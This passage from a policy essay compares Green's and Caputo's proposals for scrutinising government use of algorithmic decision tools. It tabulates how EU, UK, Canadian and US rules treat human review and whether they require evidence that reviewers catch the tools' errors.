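One good reply to Green is that people's ability to catch errors varies with the task. Allegheny County hotline staff, for example, overrode most of the mistaken scores. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency with similar evidence could go ahead. Another good reply is that human involvement has other purposes, since an official can listen to an applicant, consider an unusual circumstance and explain a refusal. These are reasons to keep a human decision-maker even where that person is poor at catching the software's errors, but not reasons to call that person a safeguard against them.

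Caputo is more optimistic about AI in government, but shares the concern that procedures can replace real scrutiny. He argues that American courts could often check only an agency's procedures because the substance was too complex. To address this, he proposes that courts defer more to audited agencies. One audit could support many decisions, which would keep the cost down.

He also proposes requiring new legal procedures when changing a model amounts to changing the rule it applies. This proposal suits a system that scores claims better than one that summarises interviews. A replacement summary model might omit different facts without changing any rule, so an agency would need a separate duty to retest it.

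Green would require evidence before an agency adopts a tool, while Caputo would reward agencies that produce it. Green's approach protects applicants more at the start, but legislators might approve weak evidence they do not understand. Caputo's approach gives agencies a continuing reason to test, but only if they expect lawsuits.

### Which rules require evidence that review works

Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is a useful standard for comparing the rules:

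| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Human role | Evidence the agency or supplier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Authority and competence to change the decision | A record of the human's involvement |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 | Ability to understand and override the system | Tests of the system; no set measure of oversight |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force | "Meaningful" involvement | Signs of genuine assessment, under the regulator's guidance |
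| UK public law | In force | Consideration of all material evidence | Results of reasonable inquiries; their extent is untested for these tools |
| Canadian directive | In force | Final decision at the two highest impact levels | Tests and regular monitoring of outcomes |
| US federal memorandum | In force | Oversight suited to a high-impact use | Tests, monitoring and assessment of operators |

All of these rules require more than a person's presence, but none explicitly requires an agency to measure how many of the tool's errors its staff catch. The data protection rules mainly concern the reviewer's role and authority. The Canadian and American rules go further and require continuing evidence about performance, but an agency can collect most of it without measuring the reviewer's accuracy separately from the tool's.

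British ministers could close this gap without a new Act. They have the power to make regulations on meaningful human involvement, and could use it to require an agency to test its reviewers on known errors before relying on those reviewers as a safeguard.
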